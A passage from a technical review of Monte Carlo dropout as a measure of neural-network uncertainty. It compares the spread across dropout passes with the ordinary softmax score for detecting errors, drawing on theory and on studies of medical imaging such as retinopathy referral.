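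| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Spread from the formula | Measured spread | Bayesian variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The noisier data should make the estimate's variance 100 times as large, but the measured spread rose by only 31% at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 16% at 0.5. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the spread.

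Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the mismatch between formula and measurement to sampling noise, but each of their estimates used a million passes and should be accurate to well under 1%. More likely, training left the weights slightly unequal, especially on the noisy data. Unequal weights increase the spread because it grows with the sum of squared weights, which, for a given total, is smallest when all the weights are equal. If so, the spread responds slightly to noise in the data, but only because training is imperfect.

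Adding the correct weight decay, $\lambda \sum w_k^2$, to the same network's loss adds $\lambda/(1-p_d)$ to the denominator of the best weight. Osband and colleagues print a slightly different term, which does not affect the argument. With 500 weights, a rate of 0.5, an average of 10 and $\lambda = 10$, the spread is 0.171. Doubling the data halves $\lambda$ to 5 under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, and the spread rises to 0.184 because weaker weight decay permits larger weights. The formula does break the exact invariance in the lemma, but here it makes the spread grow with more data.

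Whatever the weight decay, the standard deviation of the output is a fixed multiple of its mean, $\sqrt{p_d/(K(1-p_d))}$, so it depends on where the measurement scale puts zero. If the targets are temperatures averaging 10 °C and the dropout rate is 0.2, the standard deviation across passes is 0.22 degrees. If the same temperatures are in kelvins, averaging 283, it is 6.3 degrees. Most people standardise the targets before training, which avoids this problem, but the formula still does not include the amount of data.

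Larger networks behave similarly, with one exception. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network with several layers on 32,000 noisy observations of a constant. When the last layer had a bias, an added term that dropout never removes, training reduced the weights to zero and the bias alone gave the answer, so the spread vanished. Without the bias, the spread was the same everywhere and increased with the dropout rate. *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), which predicts radiation doses, found that the variance rose at every point as dropout layers made up more of the network.

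### A pattern of points with one degree of freedom

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the approximate posterior. Take a network with two weights and suppose training settles on (3, 2). Dropout can produce only four versions of it: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Training can move the first point, and the other three follow automatically. The dropout rate then determines how much probability each point gets. Even if the data showed that the first weight had to be between 2.9 and 3.1, a rate of 0.5 would set it to zero in half of the passes. (Le Folgoc and colleagues give every weight its own switch. Ordinary dropout has one switch per unit, which makes the pattern coarser still.)

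To illustrate this, they fitted a curve made of ten basis functions to noisy observations. The true curve was of the same kind, so the model could match it exactly. Dropout on ten weights gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ curves, and none of them was the true one. The approximation therefore gave the true curve a probability of zero, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite. For Gaussian approximations, the divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2.

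Giving the true model zero probability is a less serious defect than it sounds. A single trained network and a deep ensemble share this defect, because any finite collection of networks will almost certainly not include the true model. The collection's average prediction may still be good. The stronger part of the objection is that the positions of the points don't show which other weights would fit the data. Dropout turns a posterior with one peak and a posterior with two peaks into the same kind of grid.

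Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which dropout changes the model instead of approximating its posterior. Each weight gets a switch that is on with some prior probability. A Bayesian would use the data to learn which switches are probably on, but Monte Carlo dropout finds a single best value for each weight and then draws the switches from the prior. On this interpretation, the spread measures how sensitive the trained network is to a disturbance the designer chose.

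As Gal argued, a network's sensitivity to dropout can differ from one input to another even when the dropout rate is fixed. The variance helps identify errors only if it tends to be larger on the inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### Why the spread cannot peak between two clusters

Foong and colleagues prove that in one kind of network it cannot be. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, with dropout on those units but not on the inputs. Let $h_i(x)$ be the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $w_i$ its weight in the final sum. The switches are independent, so their variances add up:

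$$\text{Var}\,f(x) = p_d(1-p_d)\sum_i w_i^2\, h_i(x)^2$$

Along any straight line through the input space, $h_i$ is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in proportion to the distance from it on the other. Its square is flat and then curves upwards like half a parabola. That shape is convex, meaning that a straight line joining two points on the curve never passes below it. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance at any point on the line between two inputs never exceeds the larger of the variances at those inputs.

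Suppose the training data form two clusters, at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and the network has learned a variance of 0.01 at each. In the gap, where there are no training data, the variance is at most 0.01. For example, with two hidden units, one active for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$, the variance is $0.01x^2$, which drops to zero in the middle of the gap.

Changing the optimiser, the weight decay or the dropout rate cannot fix this, since the proof uses only the form of the network and the independence of the switches. The underlying Bayesian model is not at fault either. Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points and compared dropout with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network approaches as its layer becomes infinitely wide. Both references were much more uncertain between the clusters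 than at them, while dropout was about as confident between the clusters as at the data.

With two or more hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, such a network can approximate any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely, including a variance that peaks in the gap. But training does not seem to find such weights. They compared the standard deviation under dropout with that of the Gaussian process at 300 points on a line between the clusters. The dropout value was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the data, and adding layers did not help. When they started from a solution that already had the peak, training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is partly responsible.

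They then tested whether this matters for decisions based on the variance. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to label next, here by picking the one with the highest variance. On a dataset about ship engines with 14 inputs, they started with five labelled points and added 50. With the Gaussian process, choosing by variance gave a prediction error of 0.04, against 0.12 for choosing at random. With a one-layer dropout network, choosing by variance gave an error of 0.69, against 0.22 at random. The network kept choosing points from clusters it had already sampled heavily because its variance there did not fall, which is the problem Osband and colleagues described. The harm was smaller in deeper networks, and with three hidden layers choosing by variance was slightly better than choosing at random (0.38 against 0.43).

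In a classifier of this kind, the theorem applies to each logit and to the difference between any two, but not to the probabilities. Suppose the logit for class A minus the logit for class B has a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere, and its mean runs from 5 at a cluster of A to −5 at a cluster of B. At the clusters, the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.003, because the softmax is nearly flat there. Halfway between them, it is about 0.12. The spread peaks in the gap only because the class boundary runs through it. If both clusters belonged to class A, the mean would stay near 5 and the spread near 0.003, however wide the gap. A test on two clusters from different classes could make dropout look better than it is.

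### A flat band where Bayesian methods widen

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) is a more recent comparison that used networks with two hidden layers, where the theorem does not rule out a peak. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik generated data from a wavy curve between −1.3 and 1.3 and removed everything between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted 15, 50 or 150 points with three methods: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network with weights sampled from the posterior, and a dropout network with 32 ReLU units per layer and a dropout rate of 0.15.

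The first two had 95% bands that were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends, as a Bayesian would hope. The dropout band had nearly the same width with or without data nearby. The result was similar in two dimensions, where the training data had a hole in the middle and dropout was trained on 10,000 points, against 500 for the Gaussian process. Dropout's variance stayed flat across the hole, while its errors inside became large.

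The dropout band widened when the observation noise increased from 0.05 to 0.2. Verdoja and Kyrki's formula does not predict this, so the dropout rate cannot be the only influence on the spread. But this is a weak defence of the spread, because observation noise is aleatoric uncertainty and the spread is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Djupskås and colleagues also trained the network several times from different random starts and combined the predictions. The band then widened in the gap and outside the data, much as it did for the Bayesian methods. The separately trained networks made similar predictions where they had data and different ones elsewhere. The band matched those of the Bayesian methods even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout, which suggests that the improvement came from the separate training runs.

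These experiments used small networks and artificial curves, and the paper says that more work is needed before rejecting the method altogether. The results also conflict somewhat with Gal and Ghahramani's solar and Mauna Loa experiments, where the spread of ReLU networks did grow away from the data. The Mauna Loa networks were much larger, which may partly explain the difference. Either way, a user cannot assume that the spread will widen where data are missing.

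### Learning the dropout rate from the data

Some of this criticism came from Yarin Gal, who co-developed Monte Carlo dropout. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) acknowledge that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy and propose learning the rate along with the weights.

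The Bayesian derivation shows how. It contains the entropy of the approximate posterior, which drops out of the calculation as long as the rate is fixed. Once the rate can vary, the entropy has to go back in. For a layer with $K$ units and weights $M$, the penalty becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p_d)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,H(p_d)\right]$$

where $H(p_d) = -p_d\log p_d - (1-p_d)\log(1-p_d)$. This entropy is largest at $p_d = 0.5$, so it pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wider layers. Fitting the training labels usually favours less noise and pulls the rate towards zero. As $N$ grows, the factor $1/N$ weakens the penalty and the data win. Duplicating the dataset halves the penalty, so the lemma no longer applies.

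One technical obstacle is that training needs to know how the loss changes when the rate changes slightly, and a switch that is either on or off has no such gradient. Gal and colleagues replace it with a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the unit is off:

$$z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p_d}{1-p_d} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function is $1/(1+e^{-a})$ for an input $a$, and $t$ is a small constant, 0.1 in their code. At a dropout rate of 0.2, $u = 0.9$ gives $z = 0.9997$ and $u = 0.7$ gives $z = 0.005$. Most values of $z$ are close to 0 or 1, and 20% are above one half, but $z$ now changes smoothly with $p_d$. The method is named after the Concrete distribution, which $z$ follows.

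Gal and colleagues tested the method on noisy observations of a straight line, with datasets of 10 to 10,000 points. The epistemic uncertainty fell as the data grew. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. Those rates are still high for a problem in which 10,000 points determine the line almost exactly, so presumably much of the fall in uncertainty came from changes in the weights. In a digit classifier, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the later layers changed relatively little. Larger networks learned higher rates.

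Concrete Dropout is a good but partial answer to the complaint that the dropout rate ignores the data. Osband and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it gets to exact inference. It also did not clearly improve predictions. On nine regression datasets, its average rank for log-likelihood among four methods was 2.44, against 2.56 for dropout with a hand-tuned rate. Each layer still has one rate for all inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the variance remains convex whatever rate the network learns, so the gap between clusters remains as much of a problem.

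### More data usually does lower a classifier's spread

Classifiers with a fixed dropout rate behave better than one might expect from the lemma. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on growing portions of three image datasets, keeping the dropout rate at 0.3. They measured mutual information, which should fall each time the training set grows. It fell in all the steps on MNIST digits, 92% of the steps on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and 77% of the steps on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

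The lemma covers only copies of old examples, but real new examples differ from the old ones and change the weights. In classification, unlike in the one-layer regression network, the output's spread can also shrink while the logits' relative spread stays fixed. The spread in a probability $m$ is roughly $m(1-m)$ times the standard deviation of the logit difference. Suppose that standard deviation is always 10% of the mean difference, a fixed ratio like the one in the one-layer network. When the mean difference is 2, the probability has a standard deviation of about 0.02. When more training has raised the mean difference to 10, the probability's standard deviation is at most about 0.0001, although the dropout rate and the ratio have not changed.

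So a falling spread is weak evidence of a good posterior. Whether the spread falls also depends on the score used to measure it. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. Under dropout, mutual information fell as the data grew, but a measure based on the variance of the logits did not fall consistently. The average entropy of the passes rose, although it is meant to capture noise in the data and should have stayed constant.

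Fellaji and colleagues prove that with an exact posterior, mutual information falls on average as independent examples arrive, so they attribute the increases in the remaining steps to a poor approximation of the posterior. Deep ensembles did worse on CIFAR-10, where mutual information fell in only 42% of the steps. A larger network has more ways to fit the same data, so its epistemic uncertainty should be higher, but with both methods it was nearly always lower. In the one-layer formula, too, doubling the number of weights roughly halves the variance. But deep ensembles get their disagreement from separate training runs, so the dropout rate cannot be the whole explanation.

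The largest of these experiments is medical. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a network to detect eight findings in chest X-rays, using between about 138 and 137,593 images. The dropout rate was always 0.1, and the weight decay did not change either. More data lowered the standard deviation across passes at every stage of training and for every finding. However, each network went through its training set 150 times, so the smallest dataset allowed about 450 training steps and the largest about 430,000. Some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of training. (De Jong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving smaller datasets proportionally more rounds.)

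Hauke and colleagues also tracked the spread during training. It fell at first, reached a minimum around when the loss on held-out images was lowest, and then rose as the network began to overfit. The dropout rate and the data stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the change. The spread also depends on the weights that training has reached, and in this case its rise was a useful sign that they were getting worse.

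### A poor posterior can still rank errors

The results about duplicated data and the one-layer network concern the size of the spread, but error detection depends only on how the spread ranks predictions. If a higher dropout rate doubled the spread of every prediction, the AUROC would not change, so an arbitrary scale doesn't prevent the spread from ranking one network's predictions. The flat band in the gap is more worrying for error detection, because inputs unlike the training data may not be ranked as more uncertain.

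Fellaji and colleagues' results show that a bad posterior can matter little for familiar images. Averaged over all sizes of network and training set, mutual information from dropout detected errors with an AUROC of 0.93 on the digits, 0.80 on the house numbers and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Deep ensembles reached 0.93, 0.83 and 0.75. Foong and colleagues leave open how much such methods owe their usefulness to any resemblance to the exact posterior.

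In Hauke and colleagues' X-ray classifier, the network's ordinary confidence, from a single pass without dropout, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the spread raised the AUROC to 0.77. The improvement was statistically clear, but small compared with what the single pass achieved alone.

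## The case that one ordinary pass is enough

Some critics think the variance of Monte Carlo dropout would be the wrong score for finding errors even if dropout were perfect Bayesian inference. A user who wants to catch errors needs the chance that each answer is wrong, and the class probabilities from one ordinary pass are supposed to give that chance.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the true class probabilities for an input are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, so that among many inputs just like it, a share $p_k$ belongs to class $k$. The best answer is the most probable class, and its chance of being wrong is

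$$r = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and rejecting an input, for example by paying a doctor to look at it, has a loss of $c$. Answering has an expected loss of $r$, the probability of error, so the user should reject the input whenever $r$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the user should reject every input whose highest class probability is below 0.8. This is Chow's rule, which Chow published in 1970.

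Many users cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same strategy solves two other problems: answering as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate below a target, and getting the lowest error rate while answering a given share of inputs. If a user keeps a prediction with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance, swapping them removes 0.2 expected errors without changing the share kept. Sorting predictions by their highest class probability therefore gives the best possible risk–coverage curve. Any other score that produces the same order does equally well, so the probabilities needn't be exact.

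The rule takes this simple form only if all errors are equally harmful. If missing a tumour is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a scan with a 10% chance of a tumour is riskier than one with a 50% chance. Answering "tumour" gives less expected harm than answering "no tumour" for both scans, but that harm is 0.9 for the first scan and 0.5 for the second, where a false alarm counts as 1.

A Bayesian might object that nobody knows the true probabilities, and that the dropout passes offer many candidates for them. But averaging over the candidates does not bring in the spread. In pass $t$, the chance that answer $k$ is wrong is $1 - p_{tk}$, and the average over the passes is

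$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(1 - p_{tk}) = 1 - m_k$$

An answer that gets a probability of 0.8 in every pass has a 20% chance of being wrong, and so does one that gets 0.6 in half the passes and 1.0 in the other half, because both average 0.8. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, generalise this to other losses. They conclude that to reject errors, one should sort by total uncertainty, which for plain right-or-wrong errors is 1 minus the highest averaged probability. They call it "somewhat questionable" to judge measures of epistemic uncertainty by their performance on this task, because the measures are not designed for it.

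Predictive entropy is also a measure of total uncertainty. With two classes, it ranks inputs in the same order as the highest averaged probability does, but with more classes it may not. For example, averaged probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69 and imply a 50% chance of error. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a higher entropy, 1.23, but imply only a 40% chance of error.

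### Six predictions in two orders

With two classes, ranking inputs by $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean predicted probability across passes, is the same as ranking them by the chance of error. By the variance identity, the spread across passes is only one part of $m(1-m)$, so ranking by spread alone misses ambiguous inputs on which the passes agree and can flag inputs whose answers are usually right.

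The table shows six made-up inputs with four dropout passes each. The averaged probabilities are assumed to be correct.

| Input | Probability of the chosen class in each pass | Average | Chance of error | Spread | Place by spread | Place by chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 45% | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 0.60, 0.70, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.65 | 35% | 0.0025 | 4 | 2 |
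| C | 0.55, 1.00, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.026 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0.70, 1.00, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.85 | 15% | 0.0125 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 0.80, 1.00, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.005 | 3 | 5 |
| F | 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 | 4% | 0.00005 | 5 | 6 |

A user who keeps all six predictions should expect an error rate of 21.5%. Rejecting the three with the lowest averaged probability (A, B and C) lowers it to about 10%. Rejecting the three with the largest spread (C, D and E) raises it to 28%, which is worse than rejecting at random.

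Real networks probably rarely produce anything this extreme. The softmax is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so if the logits varied by the same amount on every input, the spread would rank two-class predictions in almost the same order as the averaged probability. This helps the spread in practice, but a good AUROC for the spread therefore does not show that disagreement adds anything. The spread may rank errors well only because it is large when the probability is near one half.

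### The softmax baseline

The practical version of the argument comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They took ordinary classifiers and used the softmax score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their results on three image datasets show both the weakness of the score and its usefulness. (CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

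| Dataset | Error rate | Average softmax score of wrong answers | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The score is badly misleading if read as a probability. Wrong answers on MNIST had an average score of 0.86, and the digit classifier gave random noise an average of 0.91. But right answers usually scored higher, so the ranking was good. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96 on tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and labelling parts of speech.

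Hendrycks and Gimpel offered the score as a baseline for later methods to beat, and showed that adding a component to reconstruct the input could sometimes beat it. The score remained a common point of comparison, and in 2021 *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* still described it as "nontrivial to surpass".

Comparisons can accidentally understate how well the ordinary softmax score detects errors. When one logit is far above the others, a computer may round the score to exactly 1, leaving all such predictions tied. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded 82% of a large vision transformer's scores to 1 on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised its AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95. A dropout average is probably less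 vulnerable, since one less confident pass is enough to break a tie.

### Fifty passes or one

The softmax score requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it, whereas Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes needs up to 50 times the computation for each prediction. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) also note in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that the network must contain dropout layers. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no retraining, but a user whose network has no dropout layers must train a new one.

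Monte Carlo dropout can require much less extra computation. Bernhardt and colleagues used 10 passes and saw no notable improvement with more. If dropout acts only near the end of the network, the earlier layers need to run only once. When the repeated layers account for 2% of the network's computation, 50 passes take about twice as much computation as one. However, the passes then vary only in those last layers.

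How much the extra computation matters depends on the use. For a hospital scan, even 50 full passes probably cost little compared with a doctor's time. For a system that classifies millions of images a day or has to react within milliseconds, a small improvement in error detection may not justify the added computation or delay.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Defenders of Monte Carlo dropout can reply that Chow's rule starts from true probabilities, while a network only has estimates. Let $q$ be the softmax score of the network's answer and $p^*$ the true probability that the answer is right. Then

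$$1 - p^* = (1 - q) + (q - p^*)$$

The left side is the real chance of error. On the right, the first term comes from the softmax score, and the second is the network's overconfidence on that input.

Overconfidence alone does not worsen the ranking of inputs by confidence. When Bernhardt and colleagues replaced each correct confidence $p$ in a simulation with $0.9 + 0.1p$, the AUROC stayed at 0.82. The defenders' reply therefore works only if overconfidence differs between inputs with similar softmax scores.

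A softmax score can easily be less reliable for some inputs than for others. Suppose two photographs both get a score of 0.9. The training data contained thousands of images like the first, and the classifier is right on 90% of them. It contained few images like the second, and the classifier is right on only 60% of those. No threshold on the softmax score can separate the two photographs, but dropout passes could if they disagreed more on the second. Chow's rule, which rejects inputs whose highest class probability falls below a threshold, also assumes that the right answer is one of the classes. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that when unfamiliar inputs are mixed in, the rule can reject every input when the best policy accepts them all, or accept every input when the best policy rejects them all.

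*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected loss on an input into the loss that would remain even if the predictor used the true probabilities and an excess called the regret. For example, a correct 50/50 prediction for a coin flip has a high expected loss but no regret. With an exact posterior, the variance is the expected regret under squared error, and mutual information is the expected regret under log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class). Rejecting errors requires the total expected loss, so both scores measure the wrong quantity for that task.

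One test of how much this matters used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and so gives an estimate of the true probabilities. Regret made up 69% of the expected log loss, and ranking the images by either quantity gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On data like these, a perfect measure of regret would be nearly as good for deciding which predictions to reject as a perfect measure of expected loss. This considerably weakens the theoretical objection, though it doesn't show that dropout measures regret well.

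The objection is stronger when the images are ambiguous and the network has learned how ambiguous they are. On Treeversity#6, a set of botanical images, networks trained on the full range of annotators' labels had a regret share of 23% and a correlation of 0.52, compared with 59% and 0.95 for networks trained on one label per image.

Regret is the right target for some uses. Chow's rule treats every rejection as equally useful. Suppose instead that rejected cases go to a specialist who charges $c$ and knows the true probabilities, but still gets ambiguous cases wrong at a rate $a$. The expected loss is $c + a$ for rejecting and $a$ plus the regret for answering, so the user should reject only when the regret exceeds $c$. Ambiguity alone doesn't justify the fee, because the specialist can't resolve it. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) builds a rejection rule on expected regret.

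Even then, the spread across passes may be the wrong measure. Hofman and colleagues note that when errors are scored simply as right or wrong, expected regret is zero if every pass favours the same class. Every pass does favour the same class for each of the six inputs in the table above, so learning which pass was correct would not change any answer.

### Averaging the passes and measuring their spread

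People who report that Monte Carlo dropout helps often conflate the claim that averaging the passes gives better class probabilities than a single ordinary pass with the claim that the spread across passes is itself a good indicator of error. The first claim is compatible with Chow's rule, because better probabilities lead to better rejection decisions.

Averaging the dropout passes can already use much of the information in their disagreement. Suppose an ordinary pass gives two photographs the same logit difference of 4 in favour of "cat", and so the same softmax score of 0.98. Three dropout passes give differences of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 for the first photograph, and −1, 4 and 9 for the second. The averaged probability is 0.98 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so the average separates them without the user computing a spread.

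If the dropout passes were draws from an exact posterior, their average probability would already be the best available estimate of the chance of error, and their variance would add nothing. The variance can improve on the average only if the average is still wrong in a way that disagreement between passes reveals. That is quite possible, since the networks that dropout produces share weights and may disagree too little. The case for using the variance as a separate warning of error therefore depends on dropout being an imperfect approximation of the posterior.

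A fair test needs three scores: the softmax score from one ordinary pass, the highest probability after averaging the dropout passes, and a measure of how much those passes disagree, such as their spread or mutual information. Jaeger and colleagues compared the first two with mutual information, using 50 dropout passes. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.937 with one ordinary pass, 0.941 with the averaged probability and 0.933 with mutual information. The differences are small, and because averaging changes a few of the network's answers, the three figures do not cover exactly the same errors. Still, reporting only the averaged probability could make Monte Carlo dropout look better than one ordinary pass, even though its measure of disagreement scored slightly lower.

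The X-ray study by Hauke and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Adding the spread to the confidence of a single pass helped a little, but that comparison does not show whether the averaged probability would have helped as much.

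## Do wrong answers show more spread on familiar data?

Familiar data come from the same source as the training set, such as new scans from the same screening programme. On such data, a classifier's wrong answers usually have a larger spread than its right ones. But where researchers have computed several scores from the same dropout passes, the averaged top probability (the highest class probability in the predictive mean) has mostly been a better guide to errors than the spread or mutual information. Papers call all of these scores "Monte Carlo dropout", so a good result reported under that name often doesn't come from the spread.

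### Sending doubtful retina scans to a doctor

The best-known evidence in favour of the spread concerns diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. Their doubt score was the spread itself, measured as the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease across dropout passes. The photographs came from a competition on the website Kaggle, with 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing. Clinicians had graded each from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4. Leibig and colleagues used these grades to define two yes-or-no tasks, detecting any retinopathy and detecting at least moderate retinopathy.

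On the first task, the network classified about 87% of the test scans correctly. When the 20% of scans with the largest spread were referred to a doctor, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%. Per 100 scans, that is 13 errors before referral and at most 8 afterwards, so at least 5 of the 20 referred scans were errors, compared with the two or three expected from random referral.

Most of the study's results use a different measure, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a randomly chosen healthy one. I will call this the disease AUC. Unlike the AUROC for errors, which ranks scans by doubt, it ranks them by predicted probability of disease. The table gives the disease AUC on the scans that remain after referral by spread.

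| Network | Task | No referral | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout after every convolution | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Dropout after every convolution | At least moderate | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Dropout near the end only | Any retinopathy | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| Dropout near the end only | At least moderate | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

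The gains are steady, and similar on 1,200 scans from the separate Messidor collection. They are smaller for the network with dropout only near the end, a competition entry that Leibig and colleagues used without changes. This may be because its spread misses uncertainty in the earlier layers, or because the network started from a higher AUC and combined images of both eyes.

### Why the comparison with softmax is hard to read

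Leibig and colleagues also report that referral by the ordinary softmax output did not improve results consistently. But they measured results by the disease AUC, which can fall even when referral works as it should, so this is not a fair test of the argument that one pass is enough.

Suppose a network gives 100 scans one of three probabilities of disease, and all three are exactly right on average:

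| Predicted probability of disease | Healthy scans | Diseased scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

The network classifies 86 of the 100 scans correctly. Chow's rule refers the ten scans at 0.5 first, and accuracy on the other 90 rises to 90%. Yet the disease AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.76, because the referred scans include five diseased ones that had raised the AUC by ranking above 72 of the 78 healthy scans. The eight diseased scans at 0.1 remain, and the network cannot distinguish them from the healthy scans at the same score.

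Healthy scans outnumber diseased ones in the Kaggle data too (about 73% show no retinopathy), so softmax referral may have looked poor partly because it was measured by disease AUC. This affects referral by spread less, because it doesn't have to remove the scans nearest to 0.5 first. The finding that the spread beats random referral still holds, but the disease AUC cannot show whether the spread finds more errors than the softmax score.

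### Later retinopathy benchmarks

Filos, Farquhar, Gal and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned the Kaggle task into a public benchmark. They used a dropout rate of 0.2 and 100 passes, and trained nine networks per method. Their comparison with the ordinary output is cleaner because both scores came from the same trained networks, and because they measured accuracy as well as the disease AUC. When the most doubtful scans went to a doctor, dropout did better on both measures for the remaining scans.

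Filos and colleagues attribute this to epistemic uncertainty, which a single pass does not capture. But their uncertainty score was predictive entropy, not the spread, and with two classes predictive entropy ranks cases in the same order as the averaged top probability. So the benchmark compared an average over 100 passes with one ordinary pass. The result supports averaging but does not show how well the spread would have done on its own.

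Filos and colleagues also gave diseased scans more weight in training, in inverse proportion to their frequency, because only about 20% of the scans showed disease at the level in question. With this weighting, a perfectly trained network would output 0.5 for a scan whose real chance of disease is about 20%, and 0.8 for one whose real chance is roughly 50%. With a cut-off of 0.5, answers just above the cut-off would be wrong about 80% of the time and those just below it only about 20% of the time, though both look equally doubtful. The weighting hurts both the single pass and the average, but it makes the result a weaker guide to classifiers trained without such weights.

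*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) again found large gains from referral. In one dropout set-up, two performance measures were about 91% with no referral. They rose to 95% and 97% with half the scans referred, and to 97% and 98% with 70% referred. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that such figures are hard to compare with the benchmark's softmax baseline, because the baseline network was trained without dropout. Dropout changes what a network learns, so a gap between the two could come from the training rather than the uncertainty score.

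### Six kinds of medical image

To avoid that problem, Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their networks with dropout and left it on at prediction time only for the Monte Carlo scores. Their six datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and the Kaggle retina photographs. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 and repeated the training five times. They measured uncertainty by the averaged probability of the predicted class and, on the four tasks with more than two classes, also by predictive entropy, but they did not test the spread.

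Neither dropout score consistently beat the softmax score at detecting errors. The same was true with two other network designs, and even ensembles of separately trained networks brought no consistent gain. The softmax score's AUROC for detecting errors was above 0.75 on every dataset, but on most of them a user who tolerated false alarms on 20% of the right answers would still have missed a large share of the wrong ones.

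Averaging also had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy (or disease AUC, on the two-class tasks), which moved by at most 0.006. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each pass is probably close to the ordinary one, so averaging changes little. Filos and colleagues saw a benefit on the same retina data with twice that rate and ten times as many passes. They also used a different network, weighted the classes and judged the scores by a different measure, so the dropout rate is only one possible explanation. Another is that their accuracy curves, unlike the AUROC for errors, also improve when a method makes fewer errors.

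### Twelve comparisons with the softmax score

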